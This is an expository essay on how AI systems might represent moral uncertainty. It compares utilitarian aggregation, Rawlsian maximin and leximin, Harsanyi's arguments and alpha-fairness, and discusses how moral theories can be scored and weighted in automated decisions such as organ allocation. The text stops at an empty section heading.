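# Representing Moral Uncertainty in AI Systems: Rawlsian Fairness and Utilitarian Aggregation in Automated Decisions

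## What it means for a machine to be uncertain about ethics

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are correct, as opposed to uncertainty about facts. Philosophers have mainly studied how a person should act when they find two incompatible theories plausible. Researchers in artificial intelligence now ask the same question about software, because programs make or influence decisions on which moral theories conflict. Two theories that often conflict are utilitarianism, which favours the largest total wellbeing, and John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst off.

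The United Kingdom's system for allocating donor livers is a working example. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone until 2018, with each centre choosing among its own patients by estimated need. A national scheme then began to offer most livers by calculated benefit. Its formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, uses 21 criteria about the recipient and seven about the donor to predict how much a transplant would extend the recipient's life, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* The older principle, "sickest first", gives the next liver to the patient most likely to die without one. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey of medical staff, patients, students and others, explains that the two principles compete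 because the sickest patients often survive less well after the operation.

Two hypothetical patients, P and Q, need a liver transplant, but only one liver is available. Without it, P would die within days and Q would live two more years. With it, P would live three years and Q would live ten.

| The liver goes to | P lives | Q lives | Total years | Years of the shorter-lived patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
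| P | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

People who agree on the medical facts can still disagree about who should get the liver. Those who want the most years of life overall would give it to Q, while those who want the worse-off patient to do as well as possible would give it to P.

### The theories

Utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed, judges an act by the total wellbeing that results from it and counts each person's wellbeing equally. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. Deontology, associated above all with Immanuel Kant, holds that duties and rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of a good outcome. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five others with the organs, even though total wellbeing would rise. A deontologist choosing between P and Q might ask whether the hospital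 had already promised the liver to one of them.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they would occupy in it. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties, then allow social and economic inequalities only where positions are open to all and the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged (the difference principle). Formal work often reduces this to maximin, which ranks distributions by the position of the worst-off. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, not waiting lists, so a sickest-first rule is at most Rawlsian in spirit.

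### Facts, theories, people and values

The familiar kind of uncertainty is about facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates it with a case from Frank Jackson. Susan, a doctor, has a patient who is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug cures the first condition and kills anyone with the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost cures both. Susan would be reckless not to give the third, even though she knows it is not the best drug for whichever condition her patient has. The liver score handles this kind of uncertainty, which better data reduce. NHSBT, the blood and transplant service that runs the scheme, updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. But the survival times for P and Q are stipulated to be certain, and it is still unclear who should get the liver.

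Moral uncertainty can remain even when the facts are known. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Susan knows exactly what the drug will do and is sure that welfare adds up across individuals. But she doesn't know whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing or as much as a human's, and she finds the two views equally likely.

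| Option | If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | If it counts fully |
|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

A credence is a degree of belief in a theory, between 0 and 1, and an agent's credences across all the theories she considers sum to 1 (MacAskill, *Normative Uncertainty*, 2014). Susan's are 0.5 and 0.5. Choiceworthiness, shown by the numbers in the table, is the score a theory gives an option to express how strongly it favours choosing it, though some theories only rank the options. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so Susan can be certain that it is not the right act. It still looks like the sensible one, since each alternative carries an even chance of a grave wrong and splitting has by far the best average score, 73.5 against 50 for either of the others. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that "ought"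 can mean either what the correct theory requires or what it makes sense to do when one doesn't know which theory is correct.

Philosophers disagree about how far moral uncertainty should be treated like factual uncertainty. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli calls the view that people ought to treat the two more or less alike "moral uncertaintism". Luca Zanetti, in an essay for the London School of Economics, doubts that the standard arguments establish this view, because risk analysts already treat some kinds of uncertainty differently from others, such as chance in the world and gaps in knowledge. His point doesn't undermine the verdict on Susan, but it weakens the inference from that verdict to any one exact formula.

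People can disagree about ethics without any of them being uncertain. Two surgeons may each have a credence of 1 in their own theory and argue about P and Q for years. Susan, by contrast, is uncertain without disagreeing with anyone. Still, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) treats uncertainty as the rational response to disagreement, and MacAskill and colleagues argue in a similar spirit that you should be less confident when equally reflective people disagree with you. This is a reason to lower a credence, but it doesn't justify using a poll result as the credence.

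Some work on machines comes close to treating the share of people who hold a moral view as the probability that the view is correct. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) uses a statistical model to infer from people's choices a few classes with distinct moral preferences, and puts these classes into a framework for moral uncertainty. If 70% of people fall into one class, a credence of 0.7 in their view follows only with a further premise, either that the share of people who hold a view indicates how likely it is to be correct or that everyone deserves an equal say. The second premise is respectable, but it concerns fairness between people and does not make a theory more likely to be true.

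Value pluralism is the view that several values are real and none reduces to another. It differs from moral uncertainty because a person can be entirely certain of it. For a pluralist, Q's extra years and P's claim as the dying patient both matter, and whoever allocates the liver gives up something important either way. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an AI system must pick one policy when it acts, and that it can do so only by covertly weighting the values, breaking the tie arbitrarily, or handing each decision to a human. This seems right, but a human doctor with one liver is left with the first two options, so the difficulty applies to any pluralist who must act and not to machines in particular. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) endorses an argument that pluralism is the only viable framework for dilemmas of resource allocation. That seems too strong, since a convinced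 utilitarian can give Q the liver without contradicting herself.

Pluralists also want a system to do more than decide, and *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that it should keep real conflicts of value visible to the people deliberating. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes another response, which is to replace the single target with targets set by different stakeholders. This may work well for a personal assistant, but it cannot work for allocating a single donor liver. Pluralism need not compete with moral uncertainty. The framework of MacAskill and colleagues allows for theories on which some options are incomparable, so an agent can hold a credence of, say, 0.3 in pluralism itself.

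### A short history

Catholic theologians were already arguing in the sixteenth century about how to act when moral authorities differ. The modern literature more or less starts with Lockhart (2000), who adapted decision theory to the problem. His main rule was to do whatever one is most confident is permissible. In his review *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart* (2002), Brian Weatherson gives the example of someone who is fairly sure that eating steak is permissible and completely sure that eating tofu is. Under Lockhart's rule, that person should eat the tofu. For cases where rightness comes in degrees, Lockhart changed the rule to maximising expected rightness, so that the size of a possible wrong matters as well as its probability.

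Weatherson objects to Lockhart's rule with the example of Jane, who is on her way to visit a sick friend when a stranger on the subway convinces her that morality demands impersonal concern for everyone, and that she should visit the neediest patient instead. She visits her friend anyway, feeling a little guilty. This breaks Lockhart's rule, but Weatherson sees nothing wrong with it. He argues that a good person cares about her friend, and that a standing desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good agent cares about both her friend and whether she is acting wrongly. Without the second concern, discovering that an act is wrong would not motivate her to change. This is a good reply, and the objection is in any case about personal motives. A hospital board writing an allocation rule still needs some procedure for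 cases where its members cannot settle which theory is right.

MacAskill's 2014 thesis argued that there are norms for acting under uncertainty about norms. It defended maximising expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of an option's scores under different moral theories, weighted by credence in each theory. The 2020 book, which describes itself as only the second modern book on the topic, develops this into a family of methods. It averages scores when the theories share a unit, as Susan's two views do, and uses other procedures when they don't.

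Kyle Bogosian applied the idea of moral uncertainty to machines in his 2017 paper *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*. He argued that earlier projects in machine ethics had no satisfactory answer to the disagreement between moral theories. He proposed that designers make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality, and he adopted a procedure from MacAskill in which the theories vote and the agent's credence in each theory affects the result.

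Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, who edited the journal issue that carried the paper, raise several doubts about it in *Editor’s Introduction*. The approach seems to assume that one moral theory is correct and that each candidate has some probability of being it, which many moral theorists will contest. Its mathematical style may suit consequentialists better than absolutists, who are less willing to compromise. The editors mention keeping a human in the loop as an alternative, but the human would also have to choose between P and Q. Their most serious doubt is that a procedure for choosing between theories may really be deciding between their advocates, which is a political question rather than a moral one. They have a point if the weights express how many people hold each view, but if the weights express how likely each theory is to be correct, the question is still a moral one.

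### Three senses of "represent"

A claim that a machine represents several moral theories could mean any of the following:

1. It produces a theory's verdict on request.
2. It holds several theories with weights and computes one decision from all of them.
3. It acts on that decision consistently, across different wordings and across cases that are alike in the respects that matter.

Producing verdicts is the least demanding task. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) cites Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced ethical judgements, as a sign that language models can imitate ethical patterns. Such a system might give a sound utilitarian answer about P and Q, and then a sound maximin one.

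A machine that had only the theories' verdicts would still have no decision, and too little information to compute one. In Susan's case with Anne and Charlotte, the two verdicts are "all to Anne" and "all to Charlotte". With just these and a credence of 0.5 in each, the machine could toss a coin, but it could never arrive at splitting the drug, because neither theory ranks that option first. To find that option, it needs to know how good each theory's second-best option is (the 49 and the 98). It also needs credences, and those elicited in one setting may not suit another. *Accounting for Context* (2026) supposes that developers elicit credences on simulated scenarios, and proposes adjusting them as the system runs after deployment, partly because consequentialist theories fare badly when time and computing power are short, and doubt about distant consequences may bear on how much credence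 utilitarianism deserves.

Even a machine that has all of this and does the arithmetic correctly can make inconsistent decisions. A formula returns the same answer only for the same inputs, and if a language model does the scoring, its scores can change with the wording of the case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting dilemmas while holding the underlying moral conflict constant. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the judgement stayed the same when surface details changed but flipped when the narrative point of view changed. Some of those flips may be defensible, since the choice of narrator can hint at facts that the text leaves out. The effect of the procedure used to elicit the judgement is harder to defend. A model gave the same judgement of a dilemma under all three protocols tested in only 35.7% of cases.

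The evidence on plain rewording is more reassuring. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios to five families of frontier models, and every family reached the same verdict on at least nine of the ten. Ten pairs is a very small sample, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The same study varied the demographic details of the people in ten other scenarios, and GPT-5.5 changed its verdict in two of them, or in one with its reasoning mode on. These results don't really conflict with the less reassuring ones, because recent models seem fairly steady when only the wording changes and less steady when the narrator, the people or the form of the question changes. This matters a good deal for people who rely on the advice. *Incoherent by Design?* cites an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on trolley-style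 dilemmas shifted users' moral judgements, and the users underestimated its influence.

None of these tests asked a model to weigh moral theories by credence. They measure the consistency of the judgements that such a calculation would need. A system can easily be consistent without weighing theories. The UK's liver score, for example, is designed around a single objective, and the same values for its 28 criteria always produce the same number, however anyone describes the patient.

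## How the utilitarian sum and Rawls's principles divide goods

A health authority can afford one of three clinic plans. Each plan serves the same three equal-sized groups of patients. The authority's analysts have estimated how well off each group would be under each plan, using a scale they assume is the same for everyone.

| Plan | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
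| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 | 4 |

The utilitarian sum ranks plans by total wellbeing. A plan's score is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where uᵢ is the wellbeing level of group i, and plan A scores highest with 21. Under maximin, a plan's score is the lowest of these levels, and plan B scores highest with 5. Plan C comes second under both rules.

Because maximin compares only the lowest levels, it can produce odd ties. A fourth plan offering (9, 6, 5) would leave two groups better off than plan B and the third no worse off, yet maximin scores both plans at 5. Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the level of the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Sorted from lowest to highest, plan B is (5, 5, 5) and the fourth plan is (5, 6, 9), so the fourth plan wins on the second-lowest level. Among A, B and C there is no tie to break, so leximin also picks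 B. Rawls states this rule in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999) but doubts that real societies will need it, since arrangements that greatly benefit the better-off can nearly always do something for the worst-off too.

The rules also require different information. Adding up wellbeing makes sense only if a gain of 1 means the same for every group. To apply maximin, someone must identify the worst-off position and rank the options from that position. In the clinic example, no group is worse off than group 3 under any option, so group 3's ranking (B, then C, then A) determines the choice. Rawls counts this as an advantage of maximin because he thinks every method of putting people on one scale has moral assumptions built into it. For example, one method scores each person's worst possible situation as 0 and their best as 1. People with simple desires then tend to have the strongest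 claims, since a given amount of help moves them further up their scale.

### Harsanyi's case for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi used the idea of choosing from behind a veil before Rawls did, and drew a utilitarian conclusion from it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) says that a person makes a moral judgement about two societies when she chooses between them as if she had the same probability, 1/n, of ending up in each of the n positions. If she also maximises her expected utility, she scores a society at u₁/n + u₂/n + … + uₙ/n, which is its average utility. She therefore scores the clinic plans at 7, 5 and 6.33, and picks A. When the number of people is fixed, the average and the total rank societies the same way.

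Harsanyi also had an argument that doesn't need a veil. His aggregation theorem, from a 1955 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, has three premises about how people rank prospects, meaning options whose outcomes may depend on chance:

1. Each person's preferences over prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Two of these are that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, and that mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't reverse their order.
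2. The moral observer, who ranks prospects on behalf of society, satisfies the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer.

The observer therefore ranks prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ. The third premise implies that the observer's score for a prospect depends only on the list of individual utilities. The first two imply that a fair coin toss between two prospects scores halfway between them, for each individual and for the observer. A function of the list that always preserves these midpoints must be linear, so the observer's score is a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

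A defender of maximin must therefore reject at least one premise. Suppose a coin toss decides between plan A, (10, 10, 1), and its mirror image, (1, 10, 10). Each group's expected level is the same as under a plan that gives (5.5, 10, 5.5) for certain, so everyone is indifferent between the toss and that plan. An observer who applies maximin to the final outcomes prefers the certain plan, because one group ends up at 1 however the coin lands, and this violates the third premise. An observer who applies maximin to the expected levels ranks the toss above either plan it might lead to, which violates the second.

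This second way out isn't obviously unreasonable. A toss gives groups 1 and 3 the same chance, and many people think it fairer than handing one of them the bad position. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967, and it is probably the best reason to doubt the theorem's premises.

The three premises establish only a *weighted* sum. If group 3 counts double, the clinic plans score 22, 20 and 23, and plan C wins. Equal weights require a further premise of impartiality and a common scale. Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about whether the utilities in the theorem measure wellbeing. The utilities come from choices between gambles, so Rawls objects that people's feelings about taking chances will influence what counts as good for them. Harsanyi replies that those choices show how much people care about things. On his account, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand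 chance of $1,000 does so because winning $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to her as losing $5. That may be the reason, but she may also just enjoy lotteries, and we can't tell which from her choice alone.

### Rawls's case for the worst-off

Rawls rejects the equal chances. He thinks that ignorance behind the veil is not a reason to treat every position as equally likely. He grants that maximin is a poor rule for most choices under uncertainty, but argues that it suits a choice with the following features:

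- The chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities.
- She cares little about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The alternatives could lead to outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls thinks the choice of a society's basic principles has all of these features to a high degree. A utilitarian society might restrict some people's liberty to increase total utility, whereas his principles secure everyone's liberties and a decent minimum. The people choosing also have to justify their choice to their descendants, who will live with the result.

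These conditions only partly support maximin in the case of the clinic plans. If a wellbeing of 1 means constant agony, they are a good reason to avoid plan A. But the guaranteed minimum under C is nearly as good as under B, so they favour B over C only if something important is lost between 5 and 4 and a rise from 5 to 7 or 8 is hardly worth having.

Harsanyi replies to Rawls that anyone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome had a probability of one, or nearly one. In his example, you must choose between a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin forbids the flight however safe it is, because the worst outcome of going is death in a crash. Harsanyi also argues that the point about descendants counts against Rawls, because all of them except the worst-off would have a complaint against an ancestor who gave absolute priority to a position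 they don't occupy.

In the clinic case, the implied probability is less extreme than Harsanyi suggests, but still hard to defend. Suppose you have a probability p of landing in group 3, with the remaining probability split evenly between the other two groups. Plan C then gives you an expected 7.5 − 3.5p, which is less than plan B's 5 only if p is above about 0.71, whereas group 3 contains a third of the patients.

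Rawls's own illustration of maximin does little to support the rule. He imagines three decisions whose results, in hundreds of dollars, are (−7, 8, 12), (−8, 7, 14) and (5, 6, 8), depending on circumstances. Maximin selects the third because its worst result is a gain of $500. But if the circumstances are equally likely, the third also has the highest average, about $633 against $433 for each of the others. This fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin looks sensible only where maximising expected utility would lead to much the same choice.

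Rawls denied that the argument rested entirely on the choice rule. If it did, Harsanyi would have the stronger case. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguishes maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and offers reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. His late defence of the difference principle appeals to reciprocity and, as Otsuka (2025) describes it in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, takes an equal division of income and wealth as its benchmark. Among the clinic plans, the equal division is Plan B. Moving from B to C gives group 1 three more units and group 2 two more, but group 3 loses one. Someone in group 3 could object to that without any view about probabilities.

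The disagreement therefore goes deeper than decision theory. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces it to different moral ideals. Rawls models autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi models an impersonal concern that adds up everyone's utility. This seems right about why the dispute has lasted. Still, some of the argument really is about rational choice, and on that part Harsanyi is more convincing. (How people actually choose when experimenters put them behind a veil is a separate, empirical question.)

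### Trivial gains and enormous losses

Harsanyi's most damaging objection concerns fairness rather than gambling. In his example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate, and that this is plainly wrong. The objection applies more generally because maximin gives the worst-off person absolute priority, even when her gain is trivial and everyone else's loss is huge. For example, it requires choosing (5, 5, 5) over (100, 100, 4.9).

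Rawls had already considered a version of this. He admits it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny, but he answers that such choices don't arise. The difference principle applies to whole systems of institutions in which everyone has equal liberties and fair opportunities. In these systems, he expects, educated talent becomes more widely available and large gaps tend to close.

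This reply is better than it first looks. Utilitarians respond similarly when critics point out that slavery could in principle maximise happiness. They say that, given the facts about people, it wouldn't. Both theories rely on facts about the real world to rule out the cases where they give their worst results. But the reply protects maximin only where the range of options really is that narrow. A program that allocates drugs, beds or loans chooses from whatever options it is given, and these may well include one that brings a tiny benefit to one person and a large loss to others.

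Economists have disagreed about how often the two theories recommend different policies. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1973 that Rawls's position does not differ sharply from a version of utilitarianism that assumes less about measuring utility. Harsanyi agrees that the theories usually recommend similar policies, but thinks they differ in some important cases, and that maximin gives the unacceptable answer in those cases.

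### What maximin leaves out of Rawls

A designer who reduces Rawls's theory to the lowest number in a row leaves out most of it. His principles come in a strict order, with equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second and the difference principle last. In his final statement of the principles, the difference principle must also be consistent with saving a fair amount for later generations. No economic gain, not even one for the worst-off, can compensate for a loss of basic liberty, except in societies too poor or unstable to secure the liberties at all.

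Suppose plan B achieved its (5, 5, 5) by refusing to train doctors from one religious minority. Rawls would reject the plan no matter how high its minimum was. A program given only three numbers per plan can't detect the discrimination, so it can't apply his theory.

The numbers are also the wrong kind for Rawls's principles, because they measure wellbeing and he compares people by primary goods, which are things people want whatever else they want. The social primary goods are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social basis of self-respect. He classes health as a natural primary good, which institutions influence but don't directly control. This can change who counts as worst-off. Suppose the patients in group 3 have a painful, incurable disease but are rich, while those in group 1 are poor. Group 1 is then the least advantaged by income and wealth, and a rule that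 favoured it would pick plan A.

Rawls's principles apply to institutions and the life prospects these create, not to single decisions. Rawls says they do not cover allocating goods to needy people who are known to the person deciding.

Rawls repeated the point in a 1974 paper, answering criticisms that Harsanyi had circulated before publishing them. Harsanyi's postscript quotes Rawls's reply that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle" and is not meant for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi thinks this defence is hopeless. He argues that his antibiotic example could just as well involve a national health service and several hundred thousand patients, and asks whether Rawls believes that morality changes at some number of people.

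He is right that a larger number of patients changes nothing by itself. But the distinction in *A Theory of Justice* depends on where goods and claims come from, rather than on numbers. Institutions produce the goods they distribute, and people who take part in them come to have claims under the rules. Dividing a fixed stock among people with known needs is a different problem, which Rawls calls allocative justice. In that case he finds it natural to distribute goods by need, "or even to maximize the net balance of satisfaction". Rawls's text therefore allows the utilitarian answer for a single dose of antibiotic or a single donor liver.

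Computer scientists often call an algorithm "Rawlsian" when it maximises the lowest score, but the name is misleading for programs that choose between individuals. The macro reply defends Rawls against the antibiotic case by conceding that his principles don't apply to it. If the reply succeeds, nobody can cite those principles in support of a machine that makes such decisions. If it fails, the principles apply, but so does Harsanyi's objection. Someone designing a triage program can still argue for putting the worst-off patient first, perhaps because that patient has the strongest complaint, but they have to make that argument themselves instead of citing Rawls.

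A national rule for allocating organs or a health budget is harder to classify. It is public and lasting, and it affects what millions of people can expect from life, so it is arguably part of a society's basic institutions. Even if it is, a Rawlsian would first ask about liberties and opportunities, and would need an account of health that Rawls's list of primary goods doesn't supply.

### Rules in between

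Few people who look at the clinic table want to consider only the worst-off or only the total. Prioritarianism, which Derek Parfit set out in a 1991 lecture, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, without giving them absolute priority. It ranks outcomes by the sum f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ), where f increases with wellbeing, but more slowly at higher levels of wellbeing. If f is the square root, for example, the clinic plans score about 7.32, 6.71 and 7.47, so plan C ranks highest.

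Rawls recognised positions between his view and the utilitarian one. He describes one, "less egalitarian than the difference principle, and perhaps more plausible at first sight", on which further benefits to a person matter less as she gains relative to others. His main objection to such compromises is that nobody has a procedure for setting their weights. One of his examples maximises average wellbeing minus some fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. This rule selects plan A if the fraction is a quarter, plan C if it is a half, and plan B if the whole standard deviation is subtracted.

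Alpha-fairness is a family of prioritarian formulas that makes the weight explicit through one adjustable number, α. Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand introduced it in 2000 for sharing capacity on computer networks. The rule maximises the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α) over all the groups, or the sum of the logarithms of u when α = 1. At α = 0 this is the utilitarian sum. At α = 1 it is equivalent to maximising the product of the levels. The products are 100, 125 and 224, so plan C ranks first. As α increases without limit, the ranking approaches leximin.

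The parameter α sets how much less a small gain counts when it goes to someone better off. Under the formula, a small gain to someone at wellbeing level u has a value proportional to 1/u^α, so doubling a person's wellbeing divides the value of her next small gain by 2^α.

| α | Value of a small gain at level 5, compared with the same gain at level 10 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | A |
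| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | C |
| 1 | twice as much | C |
| 2 | 4 times as much | C |
| 5 | 32 times as much | C |
| 6 | 64 times as much | B |

The formula selects plan A when α is below about 0.38, C when α is between about 0.38 and 5.35, and B when α is higher. To prefer B, someone using this formula has to think that a small gain at level 5 is worth about 40 times as much as the same gain at level 10. Few people who say they give priority to the worse-off can have that in mind. The formula also answers Harsanyi's objection well, because it selects (100, 100, 4.9) over (5, 5, 5) until α exceeds about 55.

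A drawback of the compromise is that the best plan can depend on where the scale's zero is set. Suppose the analysts had set zero 10 points lower, which adds 10 to every level in the clinic table. The totals and the minimums keep their order, so A is still best under the sum and B under maximin. But the products become 4,400, 3,375 and 4,284, and the best plan at α = 1 changes from C to A. Anyone who programs this rule therefore has to decide what zero wellbeing means.

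The clinic numbers measure wellbeing itself, so they already include any diminishing returns. Applying the curve to them gives the worse-off extra weight for its own sake, which utilitarians reject. If the numbers measured years of life or money instead, a utilitarian could use the same curve, because an extra dollar usually benefits a rich person less than a poor one. A self-interested chooser with an equal chance of being each person might also use it, out of caution. Rawls notes that, at least for economic benefits, average utilitarianism comes to resemble the difference principle as the choosers become more averse to risk.

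### A compromise is a third theory

Someone torn between the sum and maximin might well choose plan C, since it comes a close second under both. Someone who accepts alpha-fairness with α = 1 will also choose C, but because she thinks it is the best plan, and she may be completely certain of that. The uncertain agent divides all her credence between the sum and maximin, and neither ranks C first, so she is sure that C is not the best plan. She chooses it to avoid a serious mistake, much as Susan split the drug between Anne and Charlotte.

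Alpha-fairness is therefore a third moral theory, and α is not a credence. Suppose both agents learn of a decisive objection to maximin. The uncertain agent should move her credence to the utilitarian sum and switch to plan A. The alpha-fair agent never believed in maximin, so she has no reason to change α unless the objection also counts against giving *some* priority to the worse-off.

One cannot always tell from the formula alone which kind of agent is using it. A program might score each plan by a weighted average of its total and its minimum, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Those weights could be credences in two theories or express a firm conviction about how much each consideration matters. To find out, one has to ask the designers what would lead them to change the weights. Evidence about which theory is correct should change credences, but it should change weights based on a firm conviction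 only if it shows that the conviction was mistaken.

An agent can also be uncertain about α. If she thinks it is either 1 or 3, she can choose plan C without a theory of moral uncertainty, because C is the best plan under both values. If she is divided between 0 and 6, plan A is best under one value and plan B under the other, so she needs some method of weighing the two values.

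## Turning ethical theories into scores and weights

To weigh several moral theories, a program needs a credence in each theory and, for each one, a choiceworthiness function that scores every option. MacAskill and colleagues mostly leave aside which credences a person should have, but a designer has to choose them because the program needs specific numbers.

### Theories that measure and theories that rank

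Utilitarianism is easy to score because it already defines a quantity to maximise, total wellbeing. Clinic plans A, B and C therefore score 21, 15 and 19. If the results depend on chance, the score is the expected total. Someone still has to estimate wellbeing, but that would be true even without moral uncertainty.

How much these numbers mean depends on the type of scale. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish four:

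- On a ratio scale, zero has a real meaning, so one option can be twice as choiceworthy as another.
- On an interval scale, only the relative sizes of differences have meaning. Scores of 21, 15 and 19 then express the same theory as 6, 0 and 4, since in both cases moving from B to C achieves two-thirds of the gain from moving from B to A.
- On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning.
- A preorder leaves some pairs of options unranked, so no choiceworthiness function can represent it.

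Maximin ranks the plans B, C, A but doesn't determine how far apart they are. Using the lowest wellbeing levels (5, 4 and 1) as its scores is tempting, but it adds the claim that C falls short of B by only a quarter of the distance between B and A. A defender of maximin might accept that claim, but the rule doesn't imply it, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit the ranking just as well. The choice of scores matters when maximin is combined with another theory. With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, the average of the utilitarian score and the lowest level is highest for plan C, at 11.5 against 11 for A. If maximin's scores are 3, 2 and 1 instead, the average is highest for A, at 11 against 10.5 for C.

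Many ordinary duties raise the same problem. Someone may be sure that breaking a promise to a dying friend is worse than breaking one to a colleague, yet have no idea how many times worse. Any number she gives the programmer will be more precise than her moral view.

### Prohibitions as penalties

The obvious way to code a theory's ban on killing is to subtract a very large number, say a million, from the score of any option that involves killing someone. *Accounting for Context* similarly suggests that a deontological theory may give torture a negative score an order of magnitude larger than a consequentialist theory does, because the deontological prohibition is absolute.

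But an absolute prohibition isn't a large number. If each life saved adds one point, a program with a penalty of a million will kill someone once slightly more than a million other lives depend on it. Some deontologists do allow exceptions to prevent catastrophes, and a finite penalty may suit them if they can say how large it should be. An absolutist has no figure to give. (The same paper later concedes that utility functions cannot properly represent deontological theories.)

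Penalties also add up in a way that prohibitions usually don't. If every killing subtracts a million points from the program's score, the program will kill one person to prevent two murders. The designer could penalise only the program's own killings, but the program would still kill one person today if that stopped it from killing two tomorrow. Most deontologists think the rule against killing is a ban on killing, not a goal of keeping the number of killings low.

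Risk makes the penalty harder to set. Suppose a plan with a total of 21 carries a small chance of breaking the prohibition, while the alternative has a total of 15 and no such chance. With a penalty of a million, the program chooses the riskier plan whenever the chance is below six in a million. This may well be sensible, but the designer has now set an exchange rate between wellbeing and the risk of killing. An infinite penalty removes the exchange rate but creates a worse problem, because every option with any chance of a violation scores minus infinity. A 1% chance of killing someone then gets the same score as a 99% chance. An infinite penalty can also lead to fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence controls the decision.

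### Why a strict priority does not fit into one number

Under a strict or *lexical* priority, one consideration always comes first, and another counts only as a tie-breaker. Suppose liberty has strict priority over wellbeing, and both can take any real value. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture notes on microeconomics, gives a short proof that no single real number per option can reproduce such an ordering:

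1. At any given level of liberty, an option with wellbeing 2 beats one with wellbeing 1. It must have a higher number, so there is a gap between the two numbers.
2. At any higher level of liberty, both options beat both of the earlier ones. Their gap therefore lies entirely above the earlier gap, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of liberty has a fraction of its own.
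4. There are more real numbers than fractions, so there aren't enough fractions to go round. The numbers therefore can't exist.

Leximin has the same problem. For any minimum level x, it ranks the distribution (x, x + 2) above (x, x + 1), and it ranks every distribution with a higher minimum above both. Each possible minimum therefore needs its own separate gap between the scores of these two distributions.

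The proof is less of an obstacle in practice because Dean also shows that one number per option is enough when the options can be listed one by one, and a computer can store only finitely many values. If liberty is either secured (1) or not (0), and wellbeing runs from 0 to 100, the formula 1,000 × liberty + wellbeing always ranks options that secure liberty above those that don't. The formula fails when liberty is measured in small steps, because a wellbeing gain of 21 outweighs a liberty loss of 0.02.

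The formula also fails when outcomes are uncertain, even if liberty can only be secured or lost. Suppose one plan has a total wellbeing of 21 and a 0.5% chance that liberty is lost, while another has a total of 15 and no such risk. The risk lowers the first plan's expected score by 5 points, but its extra wellbeing adds 6, so the formula ranks the risky plan higher.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains why no other formula of this kind would do better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of a single number. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Someone who regards Z as infinitely bad violates this axiom. She considers a gamble with any chance of Z worse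 than Y, and with no chance of Z she gets X, which is better than Y, so no probability of Z makes the gamble exactly as good as Y.

### Ordered lists and hard constraints

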